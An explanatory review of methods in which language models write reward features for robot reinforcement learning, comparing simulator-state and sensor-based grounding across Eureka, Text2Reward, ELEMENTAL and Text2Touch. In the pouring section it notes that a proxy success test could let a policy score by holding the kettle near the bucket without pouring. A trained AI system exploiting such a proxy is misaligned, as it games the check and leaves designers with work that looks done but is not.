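# Grounding LLM-Proposed Reward Features in Robot Perception and Simulator State

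## What it takes to turn a named feature into a number

Reinforcement learning trains a robot's controller, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy takes in measurements and outputs motor commands, typically tens of times a second. As the robot or a simulated copy of it acts, a formula called the reward scores the resulting situations, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total score over an attempt. Designers have to express what they want through the reward, and mistakes there are easy to make. Lee (2026) warns in the graduate lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that a wrong sign, a badly scaled term or a forgotten failure condition can produce high scores without the task getting done.

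Since 2023, several research groups have used large language models to write some or all of the reward. A model can easily propose "keep the gripper near the cup" or "do not spill the liquid", but training needs a number at every time step. Code has to compute that number from a source such as a simulator's internal variables, a camera image or a force sensor. A feature is a named quantity that a program computes from the situation, such as the distance from gripper to cup. A predicate is a feature that can only be true or false, such as "the cup is on the shelf". Grounding a feature means supplying the computation that gives it a value from real or simulated data.

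### The reward as a weighted sum

Much of this work writes the reward as a weighted sum of features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₙφₙ(s)

Here s is the full state of the robot and its surroundings at one instant. Each function φᵢ turns the state into one number, and its weight wᵢ sets how much that number counts and whether it counts for or against. The goal of training is to raise the sum of R(s) over every step of an attempt.

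*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) defends using a plain sum with an argument from Ng and Russell's 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour. The argument is that linear rewards keep the computation feasible and are generally sufficient, because the features themselves can be nonlinear. For example, a designer who wants the score to rise steeply over the last few centimetres before the cup can write a φ that rises steeply there, without changing the sum.

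That moves most of the difficulty into the features φ. According to *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a person can write them by hand, an algorithm can learn them, or a large language model can supply them from a description of the task. The paper takes a set of candidate features as given and focuses on the weights, so grounding has to happen before its method starts.

A language model can do up to three jobs here: name the features, write the code that computes them, and set the weights. In an early example, *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023), Yu, Gileadi and colleagues wrote the terms themselves. Each term measures a difference, such as the robot's body height minus a target height, and the language model chooses only the targets and the weights. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, language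 models name the features and write them as Python functions, and a separate algorithm fits the weights to judgements about which of two outcomes is better. They tried this method on pandemic rules, insulin dosing and highway driving. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses a person's spoken or written corrections to specify the features and that person's demonstrations to set the weights.

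In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), the language model does all three jobs. For a simulated walking task, the only hints in its prompt were two constants and four functions for reading the physics. The model picked sensible quantities (forward speed, uprightness and torso height) but wrote terms that penalised walking faster than 1 m/s, which the task does not penalise. So a model can name the right features and still write a flawed formula for them. The experimenters kept that reward fixed, whereas Eureka, an earlier system, has the model revise its code using training results.

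Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use language models to consider the objectives people might have and identify those a program could measure from the environment's observations. Only those objectives become features, and this selection happens before any coding. With a robot, whether a program can make the measurement depends a good deal on the feature.

### Two examples: a distance and a spill

"Gripper near cup" is among the easiest features to compute. A physics simulator stores every object's pose (its position and orientation), along with exact velocities, contacts and other variables. Together these make up the simulator state. One line of code can then compute the feature by subtracting one position from the other and taking the length of the difference.

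*Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube*, from the ManiSkill robot simulator, does this with a cube in place of the cup. It then puts the curvature inside the feature by converting the distance d, in metres, to 1 − tanh(5d). The result is 1 when the gripper is at the cube, about 0.54 at 10 cm and about 0.01 at half a metre, so the score rises faster as the gripper gets closer. The code adds 1 when the gripper holds the cube, and a similar term for the cube's distance to its goal. It multiplies this last term by the "holding" predicate, so the cube's distance to the goal counts only while the gripper holds it.

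If a language model writes `spilled_volume` into its reward code to measure "liquid spilled", most robot simulators have no variable to compute it from. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, that most simulators assume perfectly rigid bodies and joints. In such a simulator, a full cup is a solid object with a shape and a mass, and it contains no water.

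The mathematical notation makes it easy to overlook that some parts of the state are harder to obtain than others. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), for instance, describes a state s that may consist of joint angles, object poses and properties such as stove heat or cup fullness. Encoders in the robot's arm measure joint angles directly, but somebody has to find a way to obtain cup fullness.

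Pouring tasks measure spillage in several ways. *Robot Pouring* (2025) uses a rigid-body engine in which a simulated arm pours marbles 1.5 cm across, and a force sensor at the base of the receiving container detects spillage. Other tasks simulate the liquid as small particles and count them. The Pour task, listed among the soft-body tasks on ManiSkill2's *Environments* page, allows fewer than 100 spilled particles. *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (Zhan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) represents 250 mL of liquid as 14,224 particles of about 0.0176 mL each. Its code uses the particles' positions relative to the moving bottle and cup to sort them into liquid in the bottle, in the cup, in transit and spilled, then multiplies each count by the volume of one particle. For a water dispenser, the same benchmark uses a method that takes less computation, simulating falling parcels of volume and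 counting whatever misses or overfills the cup as spillage. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) uses 93,750 particles for a 75 cl bottle of wine and measures the spill in millilitres.

The choice affects the reward even when its formula stays the same. A hundred particles amount to about 1.8 mL at Zhan and colleagues' particle size and 0.8 mL at that of *Gym-Anything for Robotics*. Suppose a language model writes R = φ_near − 0.1 φ_spill, where the weight of 0.1 is meant for a spill measured in millilitres. With the gripper 10 cm from the cup and 2 mL on the table, the reward is 0.54 − 0.2, or 0.34. If the code behind φ_spill instead returns a count of Zhan and colleagues' particles, the same spill is about 114 particles and the reward is roughly −10.8. A policy trained on that version might well learn never to tip the bottle. Because a weight makes sense only for a particular grounding, it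 is risky to separate the coding from the weighting without telling whoever sets the weights what the units are.

A physical robot has only the observations from its own cameras, joint encoders, and touch or force sensors, not stored poses or a list of particles. Some of these observations are proprioception, the robot's measurements of its own joints, gripper and motor effort. A program can calculate where the gripper is from the joint angles and the known lengths of the arm's links. Finding the cup requires vision. An open-vocabulary detector, a vision model that finds an object in an image from a free-text name, marks the pixels that belong to the cup, and a depth camera supplies the distance to each. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text together and answers in text or with a score, so a program can instead send it the picture with a question, without calculating any geometry.

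| Feature | From simulator state | From a detector and a depth camera | From a VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper near cup | The length of the difference between two stored positions | Gripper position from joint angles; cup position from the depth points on the pixels marked "cup" | A yes, a no or a score in reply to "is the gripper near the cup?" |
| Liquid spilled | With particles: the number outside both vessels, times the volume of one. With rigid bodies only: nothing to read | A puddle, if the detector finds one; perhaps its area, hardly its volume | A yes, a no or a score in reply to "has any liquid spilled?", based on whatever the image shows |

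Simulator state is clearly the best source for the distance. For the spill, a camera pointed at a real table may be a better source than a rigid-body simulator, which doesn't model liquids, although VLMs make mistakes about liquids too. Keypoints and visual reward models refine the camera approach. A keypoint is a marked point on an object whose 3D position software tracks, which allows features finer than "the cup", such as the height of its rim. A visual reward model, often a VLM with further training for the purpose, scores the robot's progress or success directly from images and an instruction, without computing separate features.

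### When the feature needs a value

Whether it matters that a robot cannot measure a feature depends on when the feature is used. It may be used during training in simulation, during planning or learning on the physical robot, or afterwards to check whether the attempt succeeded.

When a policy is trained in simulation, the reward is used only during training. The algorithm uses the number to adjust the policy's parameters, and engineers then copy the policy to the robot without the reward code. The code for φ_spill can therefore read the position of every particle in the scene, even though no robot will ever have that list. Roboticists call such variables privileged state, meaning simulator state that the physical robot has no sensor to read directly. Lee's examples are exact link velocities, contact forces, object pose, terrain geometry and the parameters that generated the scene. Krack,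 Jülg and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rewarding DINO* that dense rewards, which give graded credit for progress where a sparse reward gives a single point for success, often depend on privileged state.

Other components used only in training can also use privileged state. In an asymmetric actor–critic, the actor network is the policy, and the critic network estimates future reward, which stabilizes learning. The critic can receive the full simulator state as long as the actor receives only the inputs the robot will have.

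The policy's observations must still carry some information about whatever the reward scores, or the policy can adapt only in a general way. A policy that observes only joint angles and is penalized for spills might learn to pour slowly and rarely spill, but it could not learn to stop when a spill begins.

A physical robot that plans as it acts needs the reward while it runs. Yu and colleagues use model predictive control, in which a planner searches at each control step for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward, the robot carries out the action that is due, and the planner starts again from the updated state. The planner computes its features on predicted states in a simulator, where exact positions are available, but each prediction has to start from the real situation. Without the real cup's position, the simulator computes an exact distance to a cup in the wrong place.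 Learning on the physical robot also requires information from the real world, because the training data are real attempts that must be scored before the algorithm can learn from them.

Checking success afterwards requires less, often just one predicate evaluated once. It still needs a measurement from the real scene, where *PRISM* (2025) notes that automatic feedback on task completion is often unavailable. A person can look at the table and record the result for twenty trials, but doing this for two thousand is tedious. Simulated benchmarks avoid the problem because the judging program can query the world state directly. Zhan and colleagues allow this for their judging program but block it for the system under test. On a real kitchen counter, the judging program also has to rely on sensors.

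### Three forms of the sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance, or of usable signals, when something built in simulation moves to hardware. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, the difference in a given policy's expected total reward between the two. For features, the loss takes three forms that need different fixes.

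On a real robot, the policy may lack an input that it had in training. ManiSkill's cube-picking code, for example, always gives the policy a flag for whether the gripper is holding the cube, even when the policy otherwise works from camera images. A simulator can supply that flag exactly, but a real gripper generally cannot; according to a comment in the code, some people improvise one by checking whether the gripper can close fully. The code includes the cube's pose only when the user asks for state-based inputs, in line with the advice in ManiSkill's *Introduction to Task Building* to keep such ground truth out of the observations by default. A common repair is to train a "teacher" policy with the privileged inputs and then a "student" policy that imitates it from ordinary observations. Lee states that if the teacher relies on a fact that nobody could infer from the history of observations,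 exact imitation may be impossible, and either the student has to learn a response that works without that fact or the robot needs another sensor.

In other cases the policy has all its inputs, but nobody can compute the reward on the robot. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of rewards and stopping conditions that rely on exact collisions. They consider this mismatch between simulation and the robot particularly troublesome for model-based control methods, which need the reward while the robot is running. A missing reward does not affect the behaviour of a policy that finished its training in simulation, but it makes the performance gap harder to measure, because that gap compares total reward in simulation with total reward on hardware. Experimenters then have to use success rates or another measure they can take on the robot.

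Finally, the program may return a wrong value. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) uses "reward gap" for any difference between the real and simulated reward, which covers both missing and mistaken values. A missing variable usually stops the program, while a mistaken one lets it continue. Suppose the depth camera places the cup 3 cm to the left of its true position. When the gripper is exactly at the cup, the tanh formula gives 0.85 instead of 1, so a planner will move the gripper 3 cm to the left to increase the reward. The same error would make a predicate with a 2.5 cm threshold, which ManiSkill uses to decide whether the cube has reached its goal, return false for a perfect placement. Such errors are hard to reproduce in simulation. Real depth cameras have errors that vary with range and surface, and they lose data at the edges of objects, while many simulators, according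 to Aljalbout and colleagues, add simple random noise of fixed size.

Simulator values can be wrong in this sense too, even though they are exact. Deng, Li and Hanna (2026), in *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States*, expect that as tasks become more complex, simulators will fail to model all the relevant details. Wine running down the outside of a bottle is one such detail. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* models how the liquid wets the glass and separates from the lip. A fluid model without those effects could give a spill of zero for a pour that dribbles on a real tablecloth, and training on that value would not push a policy to pour differently.

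The usual defence is domain randomization, which varies the simulator's physics and measurements during training so that the policy tolerates differences between the simulator and the real world. It can help when a friction coefficient or cup position is somewhat off, as long as the real value is within or near the training range. It doesn't help a planner that needs φ_spill on a robot with no sensor that can detect water.

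## Eureka and Text2Reward: features read from simulator variables

The most direct way to ground a feature is to have a language model write code that reads the variables a simulator already stores. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) gives GPT-4 part of the simulator's source code and has it write whole reward functions, then revise them. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao et al., 2024) gives it an expert's summary of the scene instead. In both systems, a feature is a few lines of arithmetic on exact numbers. This works very well for distances and angles, but much less well for quantities the simulator does not store.

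### How Eureka writes and revises a reward

Eureka starts from a sentence such as "To open the cabinet door" and the program that defines the simulated environment, with any existing reward removed. A script cuts that program down to the part that computes the observations, mainly to reduce the cost of the prompt but also to fit every environment into GPT-4's limited context. The prompt asks for a Python function that returns the total reward and the value of each component. The function can only take attributes of the environment class as inputs, and the prompt includes the instruction "Under no circumstance can you introduce new input variables."

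GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions. The system trains a policy with each one and scores the policies on a fixed measure of task success. It keeps the best candidate and sends GPT-4 a table of how the success score and each reward component changed during training, with rules for interpreting it. Under these rules, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero, and should rescale, rewrite or remove any component that barely changes. GPT-4 then writes 16 revisions of the best candidate. A full run has five such rounds. When Ma and colleagues removed the component values from the feedback and kept only the success score, the average normalized score on the simulator's standard tasks fell by 28.6%.

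In one of their examples, this feedback could not reveal a faulty penalty. A simulated hand had to turn an object to a target orientation, and GPT-4 added a penalty for spinning it faster than 5 radians per second. When the speed ω is above 5, the formula subtracts exp(−10(ω − 5)), which is almost 1 just above the threshold and less than 0.01 at a speed of 5.5. The penalty therefore shrinks as the object spins faster, so the feature does not measure what its name suggests, even though the simulator's value for ω is exact. The task score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, and GPT-4 could not have learned from the numbers it received that the penalty worked backwards.

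### One generated reward, variable by variable

For the cabinet task, in which a Franka arm pulls open a drawer, one of Eureka's rewards reads five variables. The last column lists what a physical robot would need to obtain each value.

| Variable | What it holds | Source on a physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| `franka_grasp_pos` | Position of the gripper's grasping point | Joint encoders and the arm's known geometry |
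| `franka_lfinger_pos` | Position of the left finger | The same |
| `franka_rfinger_pos` | Position of the right finger | The same |
| `drawer_grasp_pos` | Position of the point to grasp on the drawer | A camera and software that finds the handle |
| `cabinet_dof_pos` | Positions of the cabinet's joints, including how far the drawer is open | A sensor inside the cabinet, or an estimate from images |

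The code turns these into three distances and an opening. Let d be the distance from the grasping point to the handle, d_L and d_R the distances from the two fingers to the handle, and q the drawer's opening. The reward is

R = 1/(1 + 20d) + exp(−20(d_L + d_R)) + exp(20q)

The first two terms can each be at most 1. The third is 1 when the drawer is closed and about 2,440 when q reaches 0.39, the threshold for success. The distances help the policy find the handle, and after that nearly all the reward comes from opening the drawer. That reward depends on q, which is probably the hardest variable to get on hardware because few cabinets contain a position sensor.

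In simulator training, though, the reward's gain over a bare success signal was almost 12 times that of the benchmark's expert-written reward. Its values were negatively correlated with the expert reward's (−0.30), so GPT-4 had not simply reproduced a reward it might have seen before.

### The 83% and the 52%

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated environments with ten kinds of robot. Nine environments came with the Isaac Gym simulator, and the other 20 were tasks for a pair of robotic hands. Eureka's rewards beat rewards written by human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%.

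Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. That makes 24 of 29, or 83%, so the 83% figure apparently includes ties. The experimenters limited each task's normalized score to between 0 and 3 so that a few tasks, such as the cabinet, would not dominate the average. This makes the 52% average more conservative than a raw one would be.

In another experiment, Eureka started from the human-written reward and improved it on every task tried. Ma and colleagues suggest that human designers usually know which state variables matter but are worse at building a reward from them. If so, Eureka automates the part people find hard, but someone must still put the right variables into the simulator. All 29 environments supply those variables exactly, so the experiments did not test how well the rewards would work with measured values.

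### Text2Reward's classes, and where its Franka got the poses

In Text2Reward, an expert describes the scene as a set of Python classes. For tabletop tasks in ManiSkill2, the description contains two cubes, their half-width and a Franka arm. Each cube has a pose, a linear velocity and an angular velocity. The arm has a pose for its working end, two fingers, joint positions and speeds, and a measure of how far the gripper is open. The description also includes ready-made functions. `check_grasp` returns whether the gripper holds an object, `check_static` returns whether an object is still, and `get_pcd` returns a set of points on an object's surface. The expert has therefore grounded several predicates before GPT-4 writes anything.

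With these classes, "gripper near cube" is the distance d between the positions `self.robot.ee_pose.p` and `self.cubeA.pose.p`. In a reward for lifting a cube, GPT-4 multiplied d by −0.4, added 0.2 for a successful grasp and subtracted 0.4 times the remaining height. When the prompt also included an expert's reward for another task, GPT-4 switched to 1 − tanh(5d), the formula in ManiSkill's own cube-picking code. Examples in the prompt can evidently change a feature's formula without changing which simulator variables it reads.

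Xie and colleagues compared these rewards with expert-written ones on 17 manipulation tasks, ten from the MetaWorld benchmark and seven from ManiSkill2. On 13 of them, policies trained with the generated rewards matched or beat those trained with the expert rewards in success rate and learning speed.

Text2Reward also ran two of the policies, for picking up and stacking cubes, on a physical Franka arm. No simulator could supply the cubes' poses there, so they had to be estimated from camera data. The Segment Anything Model, a vision model that outlines the objects in an image, found the pixels belonging to each cube. A depth camera measured the distance to those pixels, which gave an incomplete cloud of 3D points for each cube, and software estimated the pose from that cloud.

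These estimates went into the policy, and no reward ran on the robot. The policy's inputs were the arm's joint values and the poses of its end effector and the cubes. `check_grasp` was used only in simulation, so it needed no physical counterpart. Xie and colleagues write that a reward in code "does not need to handle perception", and the deployment is consistent with that, because only the policy depended on perception. They calibrated the setup and added random noise for the transfer. In the main text, they present the outcome in still frames and videos without a success rate, so it is hard to tell how much pose error the policies could tolerate. DrEureka and teacher–student training treat this transfer more systematically.

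### The list of variables limits the features

A language model can only propose features that can be computed from the variables it has access to. For example, the comparison system in Text2Reward, which Xie and colleagues adapted from Yu and colleagues, treats each object as a single point. It was effective on only two ManiSkill2 tasks and performed poorly on objects such as an office chair, whose surface matters for where to push. Text2Reward could include the distance from the finger to the nearest point on the chair because its classes contain the surface points.

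The model also has to identify the right variable in the list. In one of Eureka's experiments, a person watched a simulated humanoid and typed corrections. When the person complained about jumping, GPT-4 added a penalty for having both feet off the ground, computed by counting zeros in entries 54 and 55 of the observation vector. In the layout printed elsewhere in the Eureka paper, those entries hold forces at two joints, and the force sensor readings start at entry 75. The code runs without an error but does not detect whether the feet are off the ground. Named attributes such as `self.robot.lfinger` make this mistake less likely than numbered positions in an array.

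*Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (Heng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of variables as a separate search problem. It defines a reward observation space as a subset of the available state variables plus the operations on them. Eureka sends only the latest best reward back to the model, so information about which variables were tried earlier can be lost. Heng and colleagues keep a table of how often past rewards used each state variable and how much it contributed to success. The prompt steers the model towards variables that have contributed to success or have rarely been used. If the success rate is high enough, the search alternates between rounds that look for new variables and rounds that keep the variables and look for better formulas.

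The contribution score is crude because it divides a reward's success equally among its variables. If a reward with four variables reaches 80% success, each variable gets 0.2, even one that did nothing. A more basic limit is that the rows come from the simulator's existing state, so the search can discover that a neglected variable is useful but not that the simulator needs a variable it lacks, such as one for water.

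The choice of variables also matters for the policy's inputs. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) presents LIMEN, in which a language model writes two programs over the raw simulator state, one to compute the reward and one to compute the policy's observations. LIMEN trains policies with each pair, keeps a varied archive of good pairs and asks the model to modify them. The five test tasks were three grid puzzles, a four-legged robot recovering from pushes and an arm following a moving target. Joint search worked on all five, while searching over rewards alone and searching over observations alone each failed badly on at least one.

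The joint search creates a new problem on hardware, though, because the policy still needs the observation program after training, when the reward code is no longer used. If the language model includes the four-legged robot's exact displacement from the starting point in the observations, the real robot needs an estimate of that displacement at every step.

In *InterEvolve*, Xu, Bian and colleagues (2026) deliberately restrict the features a reward program can use. Their humanoid controller has already learned to push, lift and carry objects, and it stays fixed. For a new task, a language model writes a reward program made of stages, each with a reward formula and a condition for moving to the next stage. The system applies the formula to a fixed bank of stored states, and the high-scoring states determine a vector that steers the controller towards similar situations. The system computes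 the features of those states in advance, so a formula can use only features on a declared list. Before the simulator runs a program, a validator rejects it if it reads an undeclared feature.

Testing a new reward takes a few hundred simulated attempts rather than a full training run. The system also uses the program while the robot acts, recomputing the steering vector at every control step and checking stage conditions that depend on values such as object pose and contact. In simulation, these values come from privileged state. Xu and colleagues also ran evolved skills on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid using only its onboard perception. A short, fixed list of quantities is presumably an advantage there, since engineers know in advance what the robot's perception must supply.

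### Newer reward writers still assume exact state

Much of the later work improves how the language model searches for a reward without changing the variables. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges candidate rewards in a tree, so that the model can combine parts of several good rewards or reason about a whole sequence of revisions. Like Eureka, it prompts the model with the task description and the observation part of the environment's code. On the 17 test tasks, the model can add or remove reward components, change their weights or try a different structure, but it can't add a sensor or a state variable.

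In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) use images to revise the reward code, but not to compute the reward. Their system, RDA, uses GPT-5 to split an instruction into subtasks and write reward code over the simulator's state. After training, GPT-5 uses videos of the policy to score each subtask from 0 to 1, describes what went wrong and revises the code. In the motivating example, a humanoid should push a package gently to a target. Eureka's reward produced a policy that threw the package there. The success score counted this as a success, although the video makes the problem obvious.

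GPT-5 still has to write the correction as code. It can respond to "the robot throws the package" because a simulator stores the package's speed and its distance from the hands. If the video showed a problem that no variable records, GPT-5 could describe it but would have no direct way to penalize it. Lee and colleagues don't use the vision model as the reward because their tabletop experiments run 2,048 simulated environments at once for 50 million steps, and evaluating code takes far less compute at that scale.

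Zhang, Gao and colleagues, in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write a measure of progress instead of a complete reward. From a description of the state space, it divides the task into subtasks and writes two functions. Ψ(s) returns the number of the current subtask, and Φ(s) returns overall progress. The reward at each step is

R = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + b · success(s′)

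where s and s′ are the states before and after the step, γ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and b is a bonus for completing the task. The difference form has a useful property, which Ng and colleagues proved in 1999: adding it does not change which policies are optimal. If GPT-4o writes a poor Φ, learning may be slow, but in theory the best policy is still the one that the success bonus favours. The success test itself has no such protection.

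On two of the harder simulated tasks, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, this method reached nearly 100% success, while the comparison methods stayed below 15%. However, it needs exact state to compute Φ during training and to compute Ψ, which indicates the current subtask to the policy. A physical robot could do without Φ but would still need a replacement for Ψ.

### Fitting the weights to demonstrations

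*ELEMENTAL* (Chen, Moorman and Gombolay, 2024) uses a VLM to propose the features and demonstrations to set their weights. The VLM, GPT-4o, receives the environment's code, a task description, and either a few key images or one overlaid image of a demonstration. It returns a Python function φ(s) that computes a list of features, and the reward is the sum of these features weighted by θ.

The weights start equal. The system trains a policy on the current reward, adds up each feature over the policy's attempts and does the same for the demonstrations. It then updates the weights:

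g = Φ_demo − Φ_policy

θ ← θ + α g / ‖g‖₁

Here Φ_demo and Φ_policy are the average feature totals, α is a step size, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g. If the demonstrations total 60 on "gripper near handle" and the policy totals 40, that feature's weight goes up. The system rescales the weights after each update and repeats the process. Later, it shows the VLM the remaining differences so the VLM can revise the features.

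Chen and colleagues report an average improvement of 42.3% over Eureka on nine Isaac Gym tasks, with better results on eight. They counted the improvement as 100% on one task for which Eureka with GPT-4o never produced a working reward. About 80% of the VLM's first feature functions ran without errors, compared with under half of Eureka's first rewards. This supports the idea that language models are better at naming features than at balancing them.

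Fitting can also help with units, since the weight can in principle adjust if a spill feature returns particles instead of millilitres. But fitting cannot repair a feature that measures the wrong thing. Suppose φ_spill reads a variable that is always zero because the simulator contains no liquid. The feature then totals zero for both the demonstrations and the policy, however badly the policy pours. The corresponding entry of g is zero, so the demonstrations never change the weight, and the VLM's feedback shows a perfect match.

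The images only help the VLM decide what to measure. To fit the weights, the system must still evaluate φ(s) at every step of each demonstration, which requires the state s. In these experiments s was available because the demonstrations came from policies trained in the simulator. A video of a person pouring tea would supply the images, but somebody would still have to obtain the cup's pose and the amount of tea on the table in every frame.

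### What a model writes when the variable is missing

When a task needs a quantity that the simulator doesn't provide, the model can invent a variable, drop the objective or build a proxy from the available variables. An invented variable such as `spilled_volume` causes an error as soon as the program runs. Text2Reward sends such errors back to the model for repair, which cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to nearly zero. But a program that runs may still measure the wrong thing, and the easiest repair for a missing variable may well be a proxy.

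Tilt is the obvious proxy for a spill. Text2Reward has a related example: for the instruction to keep a chair standing, GPT-4 computed the angle of the chair's vertical axis and gave a penalty of −5 beyond 36 degrees. For a chair, the angle is a reasonable definition of standing. For a cup, it is only one cause of the outcome. In a slowly tilted cylindrical cup of radius r, with the water a distance h below the rim, spilling starts when

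tan(angle) = h/r

In a cup with a radius of 4 cm, water 1 cm below the rim reaches it at a tilt of about 14 degrees. If the cup is deep and the water is 4 cm below the rim, this happens at 45 degrees. A 36-degree limit would let the fuller cup spill without penalty and punish harmless tilts of the emptier one. Accelerating the fuller cup sideways at a steady 2.5 m/s² also brings the water to the rim, even if the cup stays upright. If the task is to pour, a penalty on tilt works against the task.

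In one of Eureka's test tasks, two hands must pour water, simulated as small balls, from a kettle into a bucket. The expert's reward uses a proxy for pouring. It reads only the positions of the kettle's handle and spout, the bucket's handle and the ten fingers, not those of the balls. Eureka's revision reads the same 13 positions and raises the success rate from 0.11 to 0.91. The success test doesn't check the balls either. It returns true when the spout is within 5 cm of the bucket, so a policy could pass by holding the kettle there without pouring any water.

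Eureka's feedback could not expose this, because the success score uses the same proxy as the reward. A model that takes video as input, as in RDA, might detect that the balls never leave the kettle. But in a rigid-body simulator with no liquid, the video would also look fine, and the only remedy would be to simulate the liquid or measure it on a real robot.

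## Text2Touch and DrEureka: training with simulator state, acting without it

A reward used only in simulation can read privileged state, but the finished policy must work with only the robot's sensors. Learning to do this by trial and error is often slow, so many engineers first use reinforcement learning to train a teacher policy with privileged inputs, then train a student policy to imitate the teacher from sensor readings.

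### How the student learns from the teacher

*AnyRotate* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used this method to train an Allegro Hand, a robot hand with four fingers and 16 joints, to hold an object in its fingertips and turn it about a chosen axis. Each fingertip has a soft touch sensor with a camera inside that films small pins moving under the skin. Neural networks estimate the angle and force of the contact from these images. In simulation, the program sets a target orientation 30° further round the axis and sets a new one whenever the object reaches it.

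| Quantity | How many numbers | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angles and their targets, fingertip poses, last action | 76 | Yes | Yes |
| Touch at each fingertip: whether there is contact, its angles and its force | 16 | Yes | Yes |
| Chosen rotation axis | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Object's position, orientation and angular velocity | 10 | Yes | No |
| Object's size, mass and centre of mass | 6 | Yes | No |
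| Direction of gravity | 3 | Yes | No |
| Position and orientation of the current target | 7 | Yes | No |

In its simplest form, the imitation loss is the average squared distance between the two policies' actions over T steps:

L = (1/T) Σₜ ‖aₜ(student) − aₜ(teacher)‖²

The version that Yang and colleagues use has two parts. The teacher's network compresses the privileged quantities into a vector z̄ of eight numbers. The student has to produce a matching vector z from its last 30 sets of readings, which cover 1.5 seconds. At each step the loss combines

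‖z − z̄‖² and −log π(ā | o, z)

where o is the student's current observation, ā is the teacher's action and π is the probability the student gives to that action. The student therefore learns what the teacher would do and also learns to estimate, from recent touch and movement, a summary of what the teacher knew.

Neither version of the loss contains the reward, so the reward affects the student only through the teacher's behaviour. The teacher runs only in the simulator, so a language model can still write reward features that use variables no sensor measures.

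### Text2Touch: a reward chosen from more than 70 variables

*Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human-written reward in this system with rewards written by language models. It left the distillation (the imitation stage) and the hardware setup unchanged, so that any difference would come from the reward.

Field and colleagues run Eureka's loop of writing rewards, training on them and revising them, with four candidates in each of five rounds. Each candidate trains for 150 million simulation steps, about 2% of the 8 billion in a full run. The simulation has over 70 variables, compared with about ten in Eureka's examples, and several are easy to confuse. For example, `obj_base_pos`, `obj_pos_handframe` and `obj_pos_centered` all hold the object's position, measured from different origins. With Eureka's original prompt, the models often wrote code with syntax errors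 or the wrong variable types, so Field and colleagues added a function signature that lists every variable with its type.

Text2Touch also changes Eureka's success bonus. Eureka adds a fixed bonus to the reward the model writes, and this bonus can be far too small or too large relative to the model's own terms. Text2Touch instead gives the model the bonus and a penalty for ending an attempt early as two more variables to scale. The prompt does not state the exact conditions that trigger them.

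The experiment covered five language models and four versions of the prompt, with 100 rewards for each combination. With Eureka's original prompt, the best policy from every model achieved less than a fifth of a rotation per attempt. With both the adjustable bonus and the list of variables, every model had at least one reward that produced more than five rotations. The bonus was enough by itself for Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, but GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash also needed the list. Success was still unreliable, with a solve rate of 84% for GPT-4o and between 10% and 31% for the others.

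DeepSeek-R1's best reward simplifies to

R = 1.2e^(−5k) + 1.2e^(−3.5θ) + 1.2 tanh(6c) − 0.015m^1.2 + 35B

Here k is the average distance between marked points on the object and the same points in the target pose, and θ is the angle left to turn, in radians. c is the fraction of touching fingertips that make contact at a good angle, m is the number of contacts with other parts of the hand, and B is the success bonus. The θ term is 0.19 when the object is 30° short of the target and rises to 1.2 at the target.

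The physical hand could calculate only the c term. It has no sensor for the object's pose, which k, θ and B all depend on. Its touch sensors are only on the fingertips, so it can't count contacts elsewhere.

The language models' best rewards use 5 to 12 variables, while the human-written one uses 66. In simulation, teachers trained on the generated rewards averaged 5.1 to 5.3 rotations per attempt, compared with 4.7 for the human reward. These teachers also lost the object sooner, after about 23 seconds rather than 27.

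### Results on the physical hand

Field and colleagues then ran three of the students on the real hand without further training. They tested ten household objects, three rotation axes, and the palm facing up or down. Each attempt lasted at most 30 seconds. The table gives full rotations per attempt, averaged over the objects.

| Palm and axis | Human-written reward | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 |
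|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, z | 1.42 | 2.34 | 2.12 | 2.45 |
| Down, z | 0.96 | 1.67 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| Up, y | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Down, y | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 1.78 |
| Up, x | 1.23 | 0.92 | 1.47 | 1.08 |
| Down, x | 0.65 | 0.73 | 1.31 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.99 | 1.18 | 1.28 | 1.37 |
| Average seconds before failure | 20.0 | 20.7 | 23.8 | 25.1 |

DeepSeek-R1's reward gave 38% more rotations than the human-written reward. Nearly all of that lead comes from two settings, rotation about the z axis with the palm up and about the y axis with the palm down. For rotation about the y axis with the palm up, the human-written reward did slightly better than all three generated ones.

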